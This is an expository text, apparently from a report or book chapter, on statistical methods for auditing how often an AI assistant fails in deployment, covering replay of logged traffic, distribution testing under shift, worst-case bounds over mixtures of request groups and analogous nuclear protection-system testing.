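The users' side of the conversation up to that point carries over, including the typos, odd requests and missing context that a test writer might not think of, but the later turns don't. Suppose the old assistant answered a question about a medicine with a dose, and the user then asked whether to take it with food. The new assistant might have asked for the user's age first, and the user's next message would have been a number. The logged message responds to a reply that the new assistant never gave, so Williams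 and colleagues delete it and grade only the new reply. In preliminary experiments, they got no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns. Still, the result is a rate per reply, not per conversation, and users may bring different tasks to a more capable model.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 for these forecasts and notes that the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A factor of 1.5 is good for a forecast but matters a lot near a threshold. If replay gives an upper bound of 0.8%, the true rate after release could easily be 1.2%.

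The forecasts for GPT-5.4 also did no better overall than simply assuming that it would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. Williams and colleagues tested both methods against traffic from the second and third weeks after release. They had revised the forecasts after release, but before looking at the outcomes. Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories of misbehavior, but its average score was no better. Where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer in 8 of 11 categories. Developers most need a forecast in these cases, so the method seems worth using despite the overall result.

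Replay is riskier with agents that edit files or send network requests, because an unreleased model with live tools could do the damage that the test is meant to predict. In a trial on about 120,000 of its own employees' coding sessions, OpenAI had a second model simulate the tools' responses. This model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, and past tool responses, and it had read-only access to network services. A third model was given a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, where random guessing would give 50%. When the second model didn't have those aids, the third model chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time.

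### Conversations the auditor can't read

Privacy rules often keep part of the traffic out of the sample. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts and traffic from other companies' software. They also excluded conversations with attached files, for technical reasons.

A random sample provides no direct evidence about conversations that could not be selected. If the auditor can't read 20% of the conversations and shows that fewer than 1% of the rest are harmful, the rate over all conversations could still be as high as 20.8%. To claim 1% overall, the developer has to assume that the unread conversations are about as safe as the others. That may well be false for temporary chats, since people might choose them for requests they don't want on record. Business customers could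 audit their own conversations and report only the counts, if they follow the same random selection and grading rules.

Outside auditors usually can't sample private traffic. Sheahan and Carroll offer the public WildChat conversations as a substitute, and 95% of the resulting predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Such predictions can separate common failures from rare ones but are much too coarse to support a claim of "fewer than 1%". WildChat users had agreed to publish their chats, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

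### Harm before the audit reports

An audit of live use examines replies that users have already received. If the assistant fails in 5% of October's 100,000 conversations, it has done harm 5,000 times before the developer sees the audit's result.

The grid audit avoids this because it finishes before the controller's settings are applied. The controller proposes settings, the program checks them, and the operator can reject them if the risk is too high. Manoharan estimates that the audit takes about 0.8 seconds on the 300-node network, compared with 3 seconds for checking every outage. Some uses of AI also allow checking before the output is used. A hospital that has an assistant draft thousands of discharge letters overnight could check 299 of them before sending any.

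A live chat can't wait for a pharmacist, but the developer can limit the damage by giving the new version to a small share of users first. If the developer chooses those users at random, their conversations are evidence about everyone's use that week, which wouldn't be true of volunteers. The auditor then has to treat users, not conversations, as the independent draws, because one person's conversations tend to resemble each other.

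### Detecting a fall in accuracy without grading

Between audits, a developer may have plenty of new inputs but no grades for them. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) propose a test for this situation in *Suitability Filter*. The test applies to classifiers, which sort inputs into fixed categories, and relies on their tendency to be less confident when they are wrong.

1. The developer takes labeled examples that played no part in training and records signals such as the classifier's highest category probability and the gap between its top two.
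2. A simple statistical model (a logistic regression) learns to turn these signals into a probability that the answer is correct.
3. The developer averages this probability over a labeled test set and over the unlabeled user data, to estimate the accuracy on each.
4. A one-sided test starts from the assumption that accuracy on the user data is lower by more than an allowed margin. If the data contradict this strongly enough, the filter returns "suitable", and otherwise "inconclusive".

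Putting the burden of proof on the classifier is sensible for safety, because a small sample then leads to "inconclusive" rather than a pass. Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images with the margin at zero. The filter never returned "suitable" in the about 8,400 experiments where accuracy had fallen by more than three percentage points, but it made occasional mistakes when the fall was smaller.

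The guarantee depends on accurate probability estimates for the user data, which the developer can't check without labels. Pouget and colleagues suggest labeling a small user sample from time to time and correcting the margin. Suppose the filter estimates accuracy correctly on the test set, but estimates 88% on the user data when the labeled sample shows 80%. If the allowed drop is five points, the filter should then require an estimate for the user data three points above the one for the test set. But a sample of 100 labels measures accuracy only to within about eight points. A larger sample would measure the accuracy directly, so the filter saves work only if its error stays about the same from one labeled sample to the next.

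The filter also assumes covariate shift and a representative, unmanipulated sample of user inputs. It tests average accuracy, so it is poorly suited to detecting rare harms. If the classifier is confidently wrong about a new drug that appears in 1% of inputs, its confidence signals look normal and the estimated accuracy barely changes.

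## Testing whether a sample is representative

An auditor graded 300 random conversations from October and found no failures. In December, the developer wants to know whether that result still applies. The auditor might compare the inputs from the two months and keep the October result if they look alike, instead of grading another 299 conversations.

Under covariate shift, the failure rate can rise by at most the total variation distance between the two months' inputs. Claiming "fewer than 1%" therefore requires a limit, ε, on that distance of well below one percentage point. Researchers in distribution testing have worked out how many inputs it takes to establish such a limit.

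### Four testing problems

The tests assume that every input belongs to one of k types, such as one of 10,000 standard requests. *A Survey on Distribution Testing* (Canonne, 2015) defines each problem by what a test must accept and what it must reject.

| Problem | What the auditor has | Must accept if | Must reject if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniformity testing | Inputs from one source | All k types are equally likely | The source is at distance ε or more from that |
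| Identity testing | Inputs from one source and a full list of reference probabilities | The source has exactly those probabilities | The source is at distance ε or more from them |
| Closeness testing | Inputs from two sources | Both have the same distribution | They are at distance ε or more from each other |
| Tolerant testing | The same as for identity or closeness | The distance is at most ε₁ | The distance is at least ε₂, which is larger than ε₁ |

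In each case, the test must be correct with probability at least 2/3, which the auditor can raise by collecting more inputs. If the true distance falls between the two conditions, either answer is allowed.

An auditor who wants to reuse an old audit depends mostly on the last column, but the usual significance test has the opposite priority. Canonne (2023), in *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing*, notes that statisticians typically first limit the chance of rejecting two equal distributions, and only then try to reduce the chance of accepting different ones. With 50 inputs from each month, such a test will usually find "no significant difference" even if the months differ a lot, so that result isn't evidence that they are close.

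### Counting matches

An auditor can test whether all types of input are equally likely by counting matches, meaning pairs of inputs of the same type. Suppose there are k = 10,000 types and she collects m = 2,000 inputs. These form 2,000 × 1,999/2 = 1,999,000 pairs. If all types are equally likely, each pair matches with probability 1/10,000, so she should expect about 200 matches.

Any other distribution produces more. If type i has probability p_i, two inputs match with probability

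Σ p_i² = 1/k + Σ (p_i − 1/k)².

At a total variation distance of 0.25, the absolute differences between p_i and 1/k add up to 0.5. The sum of their squares is smallest when all the differences have the same size, 0.5/k, which gives k × (0.5/k)² = 0.25/k. The probability of a match is therefore at least 1.25/k, and the auditor should expect at least about 250 matches.

With a uniform source, the count has a standard deviation of about 14, so if she sets the cutoff at 225, she will wrongly reject that source about 4% of the time. One source at distance exactly 0.25 makes half the types three times as common as the other half, and she will wrongly accept it about 7% of the time.

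More than 80% of the types never appear among her 2,000 inputs, so she has learned almost nothing about the probability of any particular type. Estimating the whole distribution to within ε takes on the order of k/ε² inputs, or 160,000 here.

The test needs so few inputs because the number of pairs grows with the square of m. The expected number of matches is about m²/2k, so with a hundred times as many types, the auditor needs only ten times as many inputs to see the same number of matches. With a million equally likely types, 20,000 inputs again give about 200. (The same arithmetic is behind the birthday paradox, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday.)

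No test can work with a sample much smaller than √k, and Canonne gives a short argument for this. A source that uses only half of the types, chosen at random, is at distance 0.5 from uniform. But if m is much smaller than √k, the inputs will almost certainly all be of different types, whichever of the two sources they come from. The auditor doesn't know which half to look for, so she can't tell the sources apart from a list without repeats.

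The number of inputs needed also depends on ε, because a smaller distance adds fewer matches. At distance ε, the expected number of matches exceeds the uniform count of m²/2k by a factor of at least 1 + 4ε², while random fluctuation is roughly the square root of the count. By this rough calculation, the excess is detectable once m is large compared with √k/ε². Goldreich and Ron, who proposed the test in 2000, showed only that √k/ε⁴ inputs were enough. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2016), in *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness*, proved that the same test needs only about √k/ε². For ε = 0.05, that is 400 times fewer.

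### Comparing real sources

Some real requests are more common than others, so an auditor will usually need one of the other tests. If she generated her audit prompts from a script with fixed probabilities, she knows P exactly and can use identity testing.

She can turn this into a uniformity test. Suppose the script produces 70% recipe requests, 20% medicine questions and 10% travel questions. She sets up ten bins, assigns seven to recipes, two to medicines and one to travel, and puts each user's request into a random bin for its topic. All ten bins are equally likely if users follow the script's proportions, and otherwise the distribution over bins is exactly as far from uniform as the users' proportions are from the script's. Probabilities that don't divide evenly into bins require rounding, which raises the number of requests she needs by a constant factor.

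Identity testing therefore has the same rate as uniformity testing, √k/ε². Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability*, credit Paninski with the optimal rate for uniformity, in 2008, and Valiant and Valiant with the first proof for identity, in 2014. They also worked out the cost of a lower error probability δ. An auditor can always repeat a test on separate batches and take the majority answer, but this multiplies the number of inputs by a factor proportional to log(1/δ). Their own test needs about

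(√(k × log(1/δ)) + log(1/δ))/ε²

inputs. When k is large, reducing the error from 5% to 0.1% then takes about 1.5 times as many inputs, compared with 2.3 times for repetition.

The auditor knows neither the distribution of October's traffic nor that of December's, so she has to use closeness testing to compare them. In *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, first presented in 2000, Batu, Fortnow and colleagues (2010) compare matches within each sample with matches between the two. If the distributions are equal, an October input is as likely to match a December input as another October input. Very common types produce most of the matches and most of the noise, so Batu and colleagues compare their counts directly and use matches only for the other types.

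Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, found a simpler test. The auditor draws about m inputs from each month, counts how often each type appears in October (X) and in December (Y), and adds up

((X − Y)² − X − Y)/(X + Y)

over all types that appear. A type that she sees only once adds nothing. A type that she sees twice adds 1 if both inputs come from the same month, and subtracts 1 if there is one from each. When the months have the same distribution, these two outcomes are equally likely, and the total averages zero. The test reports a difference if the total exceeds a constant times √m.

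Closeness testing needs on the order of k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) or √k/ε² inputs from each source, whichever is larger. For k = 10,000, the first term is larger whenever ε is above 0.1. Closeness testing needs more inputs than identity testing because common types can hide a difference between rare ones. In the hardest cases, both months share some fairly common types but have no rare types in common, so almost every match comes from the shared types. In identity testing, the auditor would know how many of these matches to expect, but here she has to estimate that number from the same data.

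### What "optimal" means

Chan and colleagues proved that their rate is optimal, and the √k/ε² rate for identity testing is also optimal. Both results concern the worst case. For some distributions, every test that uses far fewer inputs will be wrong too often. Others can be much easier to test, and an auditor needs few inputs when the reference distribution puts nearly all its probability on a few types. Valiant and Valiant found a formula for the number of inputs identity testing needs for a particular reference, and a test that achieves it. This helps an auditor whose users mostly ask the same few hundred things.

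The rates also leave out constant factors. In the example with 10,000 types, √k/ε² is 1,600, close to the 2,000 inputs that worked reasonably well, but other tests can have much larger constants. An auditor should use the rates to see how the required sample size grows, and find the actual number by simulating her test on made-up sources at the distance she cares about.

### Small differences between periods

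The tests so far only have to accept distributions that are exactly equal, but traffic always differs somewhat from month to month. In December, for example, more users ask about gifts and flu. If the auditor collects enough inputs, a good equality test will eventually reject every new month, even when the differences are too small to affect the safety claim. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021) make a similar objection to equality testing in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* and note that statisticians have long complained about it.

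Tolerant testing solves this problem but needs many more samples, because an auditor who only counts matches can't distinguish a tiny change concentrated in one type from a large change spread over thousands. Suppose all 10,000 types were equally likely in October. In December one puzzle goes viral and takes up an extra 0.5% of the traffic, and the share of every other type shrinks slightly. The total variation distance is 0.005, but the expected number of matches among 2,000 inputs is again about 250, the same as for the source at distance 0.25 in which half the types were three times as common as the others.

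Valiant and Valiant constructed pairs of distributions in which one is close to uniform over all k types of input and the other is close to uniform over only half of them. Samples from the two contain nearly the same numbers of types seen twice, three times and so on, and no test can tell the distributions apart with fewer than about k/log k inputs.

| Task, for a fixed ε | How the cost depends on k | Increase when k grows from 10,000 to 1,000,000 |
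| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity testing | √k | 10 times |
| Closeness testing | k^(2/3) | 22 times |
| Tolerant testing, with ε₁ half of ε₂ | k/log k | 67 times |
| Estimating the whole distribution | k | 100 times |

Tolerant testing is therefore barely cheaper than estimating every type's probability. Canonne, Jain and colleagues worked out the cost for other choices of ε₁ and ε₂. Up to constants and one logarithmic factor, tolerant identity testing takes

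√k/ε₂² + (k/log k) × max(ρ, ρ²), where ρ = ε₁/ε₂².

The formula for closeness adds the same second term to the closeness rate. When ε₁ is zero, that term disappears and the test needs only as many samples as an ordinary equality test. A very small tolerance also requires no extra samples, but for k = 10,000 that tolerance is at most about one percentage point, ignoring constant factors. Keeping ε₁ and ε₂ in proportion doesn't reduce the number of samples needed, because ρ depends on the square of ε₂. If the auditor halves both, ρ doubles, and once ρ is above 1 the second term quadruples.

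To support a claim about rare failures, the auditor needs a small ε₂, because they must add any undetected difference to the failure rate, and a nonzero ε₁, because inputs vary from month to month. Both choices increase the number of samples the test needs. Testing only the input features that the safety conclusion depends on can require fewer samples.

### One conversation per user

The tests also assume that all the inputs from a source come from one distribution, but users differ. *Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples* (Garg, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2023) shows that taking exactly one conversation from each person in a panel, which might seem fair, is a surprisingly bad way to test the average distribution over all users.

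Suppose there are k/2 users. In one world, each user always asks about a single topic that nobody else asks about. In the other, each user switches evenly between two topics that nobody else asks about. With one conversation per user, the auditor sees k/2 different topics, once each, in both worlds. But the average distribution is uniform over all k topics in the second world and covers only half of them in the first. So the number of users she needs grows linearly with k.

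Two conversations per user are enough to fix this, because they match for every user in the first world but for only about half of users in the second. Garg and colleagues prove that uniformity and identity testing then take on the order of √k/ε² + 1/ε⁴ inputs, which matches the ordinary rate unless ε is very small. Their proof for closeness testing uses three conversations per user and k^(2/3)/ε^(8/3) inputs, though they expect two conversations per user to be enough.

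The auditor also has to record which conversations came from the same user. If she pools the conversations without this record, no test of uniformity works, even with a number of inputs proportional to k. A privacy rule that keeps only one conversation per person, or removes the labels linking them, could therefore greatly increase the number of inputs needed to compare distributions. An auditor who can draw at random from all logged conversations avoids the problem, because each draw then comes from the average distribution, and some users will appear more than once by chance.

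### Logs that contain irrelevant inputs

Sometimes only part of a log comes from the population the claim is about. Suppose a health service wants to check whether its patients ask the mix of questions its audit assumed. Its log also contains questions from staff, who make up 90% of users. Drawing entries from the log is easy, but finding out whether a patient wrote one requires contacting the author, which takes time and intrudes on their privacy.

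If a fraction λ of the entries is relevant, the auditor can draw √k/(ε²λ) entries and check all of them for relevance. Black and Ye (2025), in *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries*, prove that she can check fewer entries if she draws more. With m draws, for m up to about k, identity testing needs on the order of k/(m × ε⁴ × λ²) checks, so doubling the draws halves the number of checks. In closeness testing, doubling the draws cuts the number of checks to a quarter.

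For example, take a million types, λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, and ignore constants.

| Entries drawn | Entries checked for relevance |
| --- | --- |
| 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 320,000 | 80,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 25,600 |
| 160 million | 160 |

The last row uses a different method, whose bounds also leave out logarithmic factors. Counting matches gives some idea of why extra draws help. An entry whose type appears only once can't be part of a match, so checking its relevance adds nothing to the count. More draws produce more repeated types, and the auditor can choose which of them to check.

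Black and Ye also show that identity testing still works if an adversary chooses the irrelevant entries after seeing the relevant ones, though the number of checks grows by a logarithmic factor. That could matter if bots are flooding a public chat assistant with requests.

These checks establish only who sent an input, not whether the assistant's answer was harmful. The reduction in checks also doesn't extend to estimating a failure rate. Black and Ye prove that estimating a single probability among the relevant inputs to within ε takes on the order of 1/(ε²λ) checks, however many entries the auditor draws. Drawing that many entries and checking them all is enough.

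### Free text has too many types

Counting types makes sense for menu choices or standard forms, but users of a chat assistant can type anything. Even if only 10^20 different conversations were plausible, which is surely far too low, √k would be ten billion. Long conversations almost never recur word for word, so the match count will be close to zero whether or not the months differ. Canonne explains in the later survey that testing closeness in total variation is impossible for continuous data without further assumptions. Free text isn't strictly continuous, but it behaves much the same at any realistic sample size.

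So the auditor has to compare something simpler than the full text, such as its topic. This can reveal a shift but can't rule one out, because applying the same function to two sources can reduce the total variation distance between them but, by the *data processing inequality*, can't increase it. If the topics in October and December are 0.1 apart, the full conversations are at least 0.1 apart. But if the topics have identical proportions, the conversations could still be any distance apart, up to 1.

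**Coarse categories.** With 50 topics, the months are easy to compare, and the auditor may have enough data to estimate every topic's share. An automatic labeler that makes mistakes can still be used to detect a shift, as long as it treats both months the same way, because the inequality also holds for functions with random errors.

Comparing topics doesn't check the mix of questions within each topic. In the running example, 10% of the audited requests are medicine questions, and the assistant fails 4% of them. Suppose it fails 2% of questions about doses and 12% of those about drug interactions, and one medicine question in five concerns interactions. If that share rises to three in five, the failure rate for medicine questions doubles to 8%, and the overall rate rises from 0.49% to 0.89%. The share of medicine questions hasn't changed, so comparing topics wouldn't reveal the shift. Splitting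 medicine into two topics would, but the mix within drug interactions could also shift, and every split increases k.

**Comparing embeddings.** An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The auditor can train a classifier to predict from the embeddings which month a conversation came from, then test it on held-out conversations. If the two error rates add up to less than 100%, the months differ, and the total variation distance between them is at least the shortfall, a standard result that Canonne gives. For example, if the classifier mistakes 40% of October conversations for December ones and 45% of December conversations for October ones, the distance is at least 0.15, apart from sampling error.

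Training a classifier to tell the months apart can detect shifts that no list of topics covers. But if the classifier does no better than chance, the months may still differ, because the classifier may be poor or the embedding may have lost the relevant detail. Questions about 5 mg and 50 mg of the same drug might have almost identical embeddings even if only one of the answers is dangerous.

**Reweighting by a model of use.** An auditor who knows that the audit mix is wrong can correct for it by reweighting the results. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes this for systems such as obstacle detectors on trains. His example is an image classifier that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an accuracy of about 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure about 86%. Germany has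 about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there should be 90.7%. Both testers would get this figure if they weighted their cat and dog results by that ratio.

For trains, the modeler lists what can occur, such as kinds of track, signals, weather and people, and divides each into classes. There are far too many combinations of classes to assign probabilities one by one, so the modeler gives a probability for each feature and describes how the features depend on each other (fewer pedestrians when it rains, for example). An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations. Testers can sample new cases from this model. They can also assign existing test cases to its classes and reweight the results, which is usually easier than collecting a new representative set.

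Reweighting makes the bound less precise when the audit has few cases in a class that is common in use. Suppose 270 of the 300 clean conversations are about recipes and 30 are about medicines, but the proportions in use are 70% and 30%. Thirty clean checks can't rule out a failure rate of 9.5% on medicine questions. The upper confidence bound for the overall rate is therefore 0.3 × 9.5%, or about 2.9%, compared with 0.99% under the audit's mix. If the audit has no cases from a class, reweighting can't supply the missing evidence.

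The model's probabilities may also be wrong, but the auditor can compare them with logs once the system is in use. A harder problem is that reweighting assumes audited and deployed inputs in the same class cause failures at the same rate. Wiesbrock recommends dividing the classes until inputs in the same class are about equally likely to cause a failure, but he concedes that doing this systematically is hardly possible with realistic resources. He argues that even a rough model is better than none, citing experiments in which rough models gave better results than test sets built to cover combinations of features. That seems right for estimating average accuracy, but it is less reassuring for a claim about rare failures, because a single undivided class could contain most of them. Trains run on known tracks past a fixed set of signals, but nobody has a comparable inventory of what people ask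 a chat assistant.

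## Bounding the failure rate over a set of plausible distributions

The assistant could fail less than 1% of the time under many different mixes of requests, so the developer doesn't need to show that the audit's inputs match real ones. The auditor can bound the highest failure rate that any distribution in a plausible set could produce, without assuming that Q equals P.

An auditor can define the set of plausible distributions by limiting how far the deployment distribution Q may be from the audited distribution P, or by naming groups of inputs that Q may mix in any proportions.

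### Three limits on the shift

Let f(x) be the probability that the assistant fails on input x. Under covariate shift, f is the same in the audit and in use, so

R_P = Σ P(x) f(x) and R_Q = Σ Q(x) f(x).

The difference R_Q − R_P is Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) f(x). It is largest if the assistant always fails on the inputs that became more common and never fails on the others. The sum is then the total probability that those inputs gained, which is the total variation distance. This gives the first bound:

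R_Q ≤ R_P + total variation distance.

If R_P is 1% and the distance is 0.05, R_Q is at most 6%.

The auditor can instead assume a density ratio bound, meaning that no input is more than Γ times as likely in use as in the audit. Replacing Q(x) by Γ × P(x) in the formula for R_Q gives

R_Q ≤ Γ × R_P,

which is 5% for Γ = 5.

The third bound uses the χ² divergence,

χ² = Σ (Q(x) − P(x))²/P(x).

This is the average, over audit inputs, of the squared relative change in an input's probability. It equals 1 if, for example, half the traffic doubles and the other half disappears. Let r(x) = Q(x)/P(x) − 1 be the relative change. Its average under P is zero, so subtracting the constant R_P from f changes nothing:

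R_Q − R_P = Σ P(x) r(x) (f(x) − R_P).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of Σ P(x) r(x)², which is √χ², times the square root of the variance of f. Because f lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most R_P(1 − R_P). Therefore

R_Q ≤ R_P + √(χ² × R_P(1 − R_P)),

or about 11% for χ² = 1.

None of these bounds depends on k, the number of input types. A closeness test needs more inputs as k grows because it has to detect a difference between P and Q. Here the auditor assumes a limit on the difference and only has to estimate R_P, which takes the same number of checks for ten input types as for 10^20.

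She doesn't know R_P exactly, but all three bounds rise with it as long as it is below one half, so she can use its upper confidence bound instead. If that bound is correct, the limits for every Q in the plausible set follow by arithmetic, so a single audit at 95% confidence covers infinitely many distributions without a correction for multiple comparisons.

The bounds can differ a lot for the same shift. In the running example, medicine questions increase from 10% to 30% of requests, and the failure rate rises from 0.49% to 1.27%.

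| Measure of the shift | Its value | Resulting bound on R_Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total variation distance | 0.2 | 20.5% |
| χ² divergence | 0.44 | 5.1% |
| Density ratio bound Γ | 3 | 1.47% |

The total variation bound is so high because it allows all of the extra 20% of traffic to be inputs on which the assistant always fails, even if such inputs were very rare in the audit. With Γ = 3, their share of traffic can at most triple. This makes Γ the most useful of the three for rare failures. To claim "fewer than 1%" with Γ = 3, the auditor must show that R_P is below a third of a percent, which takes 898 clean checks. With χ² = 0.44 she would need about 14,000, and with a total variation distance of 0.2 no audit would be large enough.

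A single deployment input with probability zero under P makes Γ infinite. For example, questions about a drug released after the audit had probability zero in the audit, so no multiple of R_P can bound the failures they cause. The χ² divergence also becomes infinite in this case, and *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) shows with a small construction that inputs that are merely very rare in the audit can make it very large. If some region of inputs has probability one in a billion in the audit and one in a thousand in use, Γ is a million and χ² is about 1,000, although these inputs can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate.

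The remedy is to treat such inputs separately. If they make up at most a share τ of real use, and Γ holds for everything else, then

R_Q ≤ τ + Γ × R_P.

With τ = 0.3% and Γ = 3, the auditor needs 1,283 checks with no failures to support the 1% claim. If new kinds of request could make up more than 1% of traffic, the auditor can't support the claim without checking some of them.

### A certificate for black-box classifiers

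The three bounds don't depend on how the system works inside. Many earlier guarantees of this type did, because they measured the shift by Wasserstein distance and required the model to respond smoothly to small changes in its input. Researchers can verify this only for small neural networks, and a yes-or-no outcome such as failure isn't smooth anyway. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, avoided the requirement by using the Hellinger distance H, where

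H² = ½ Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))².

H is 0 for equal distributions and 1 for distributions with no inputs in common. If H is at most ρ, and a is short for ρ²(2 − ρ²), they prove that

R_Q ≤ R_P + 2(1 − ρ²)√(a × R_P(1 − R_P)) + a(1 − 2R_P),

provided that ρ² is no larger than 1 − √R_P. For R_P = 1% and ρ = 0.1, the bound is 5.7%. In the running example H is about 0.18 and the bound is 10.4%, so it falls between the χ² and total variation bounds. Unlike Γ and χ², H stays finite when some inputs are absent from the audit.

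The method needs only a list of outcomes, so Weber and colleagues could apply it to a large image classifier on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 kinds of object. They also tested it on CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of image) and on Yelp reviews, with 100,000 random changes to the mix of classes, some of which added classes the classifier had never seen. The certificates held but were usually very loose, partly because random changes rarely produce the worst case.

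Another experiment came much closer to the worst case. Weber and colleagues colored handwritten digits so that 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red, and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. It learned to go by color, so it failed when they swapped the colors. If 5% of the digits in use have swapped colors, the classifier fails on about 5% of all digits in use, and the formula also gives 5% for R_P = 0.

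For small samples, Weber and colleagues estimate R_P with Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any bounded score but gives a loose bound when failures are rare. After 300 checks with no failures, and with a 5% risk of error split between two estimates, it gives an upper bound of 7.8% on R_P. An auditor can instead use the exact bound of 0.99% in the formula above.

Weber and colleagues concede that estimating the Hellinger distance from data is hard and largely an open problem. So the user of the certificate has to assume a value for ρ, just as the user of the density ratio bound has to assume one for Γ.

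### Any mixture of groups

Now suppose the auditor sorts requests into ten groups, such as recipes, medicines and travel, and R_g is the failure rate in group g. If a share w_g of real requests falls in group g, then

R_Q = Σ w_g R_g ≤ the largest R_g,

because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. This is true for any shares, even if one group takes over all the traffic, so the auditor doesn't need to limit the shift between groups. In the running example the bound is 4%, the rate for medicine questions, whatever the users ask.

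To claim that fewer than 1% of requests fail under every mixture of the groups, an auditor has to show that fewer than 1% fail in each group. By the zero-failure bound, showing this at 95% confidence takes 299 checks without a failure in each group, or 2,990 for ten groups.

The auditor doesn't need the usual correction for running ten tests with a 5% error rate each, because she makes the claim only if every group passes. If the claim is false, at least one group has a failure rate of 1% or more. That group passes at most 5% of the time, so she makes a false claim at most 5% of the time. For the same reason, if some checks find failures, she can compute an exact 95% upper confidence bound on each group's failure rate and report the largest as a 95% bound for the worst group.

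The auditor needs a correction when the developer acts on the groups separately, for example by launching the assistant only for the groups that pass. If all ten have a failure rate of exactly 1%, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. To keep the total risk at 5%, the auditor can allow each group a 0.5% chance of passing wrongly, which raises the requirement to 528 clean checks per group. She needs the same correction if she publishes ten separate bounds and wants 95% confidence that all of them are true.

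The rule without a correction protects users well but very often rejects good systems. An assistant that fails 0.2% of the time in every group has a 55% chance of passing each 299-item audit, but a 0.25% chance of passing all ten. Even the 773-check design, which allows three failures per group, would pass it slightly less than half the time.

The rule also assumes that the failure rate within each group stays the same. This requires the system's behavior and the mix of inputs inside the group to be stable, and the example of drug interactions in the last section shows how the mix can change. An auditor who expects the mix to change can combine the two methods by allowing any mixture of groups and a density ratio of up to Γ inside each one. With Γ = 3, each group needs 898 clean checks.

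### Groups found by looking at the results

Often nobody knows in advance which requests are risky. The auditor can search her results for a group with an unusually high failure rate, but if she checks enough groups, some will look bad by chance. And if she then redefines the groups until none looks bad, the result is little evidence of safety.

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, address this for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools. A developer may compare several workflows, meaning ways of organizing the agent's steps, and pick the one with the highest average success. Xu and colleagues ask whether the winner keeps its advantage when some type of task becomes more common:

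1. They split the tasks into a discovery half and a confirmation half, and fix in advance which claims they will test.
2. On the discovery half, they search for the change in task mix that most weakens the winner's advantage. The new weights may depend only on features known before the agent starts, such as the length of the goal or the tools it requires.
3. They reject changes that exceed a preset size or rest on too few tasks.
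4. They freeze the rule, apply it to the confirmation half, and compute uncertainty bounds for all planned claims jointly. If the rule was unstable under small changes to the discovery data, they make no claim.

They tried this on 80 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers, with three workflows and two runs of each. With the model Qwen3-8B, adding a planner and a verifier improved the success rate by 3.75 percentage points in the discovery half and by zero in the confirmation half. With a second model, the winning workflow was 2.5 points ahead in the confirmation half, but the uncertainty was too large to confirm the gain. The method confirmed none of the 20 claims they had planned for the two models.

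Forty confirmation tasks can detect only large effects, so they don't show that the workflows are equally good. In Xu and colleagues' simulations with 200 tasks and a planted weakness, the method found and confirmed the weakness 64.6% of the time. They say the method covers only the task types in the benchmark and the allowed shifts, and isn't a certificate for deployment.

The same split applies directly to failure rates. If long conversations about medicines look risky in the auditor's first sample, she can add them as a group, but she needs a fresh sample from that group to bound its failure rate.

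### Protection systems and the wrong test mix

Nuclear engineers faced this problem before AI auditors did. A reactor's protection system must shut the reactor down in an emergency, such as an abnormal rise in pressure. Engineers test the system's software on simulated emergencies. For the Sizewell B power station in Britain, they used 5,000 simulations to support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 emergencies. The usual calculation is valid only if each kind of emergency is as common in the tests as in operation, but nobody knows exactly how often rare emergencies will happen.

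Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, worked out what remains of the claim when the two mixes differ. Suppose class i makes up a share p_i of real demands and the engineers ran n_i tests on it, all without failure. They consider every combination of class failure rates under which a clean result would have had a probability of at least 5%, and look for the one with the highest overall failure rate. If every class has at least a few tests, that rate is at most

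3 × the largest value of p_i/n_i,

where 3 stands for ln(1/0.05). Compared with the bound for a matching mix, 3/N for N tests in total, this is larger by the highest ratio of a class's share in operation to its share in the tests. That ratio is Γ, calculated over classes.

In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, 3,000 tests without a failure, spread over five classes, give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. One class has only six of the tests, or 0.2%. If that class makes up 10.2% of inputs in operation, Γ is 10.2/0.2 = 51 and the bound rises to 5.1%, though an exact calculation gives 4.0%. They suggest thinking of this adjustment as discarding tests until the rest match the operational mix, which leaves about 59 (3,000/51).

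The solution is to test rare classes more than their expected share requires. Adding 300 tests on the rare class increases the total by 10% and gives a bound of 0.22% for the same shift. Adding 300 tests on every class preserves the original 0.1% bound for any change in the mix that raises no class's share by more than 10 percentage points.

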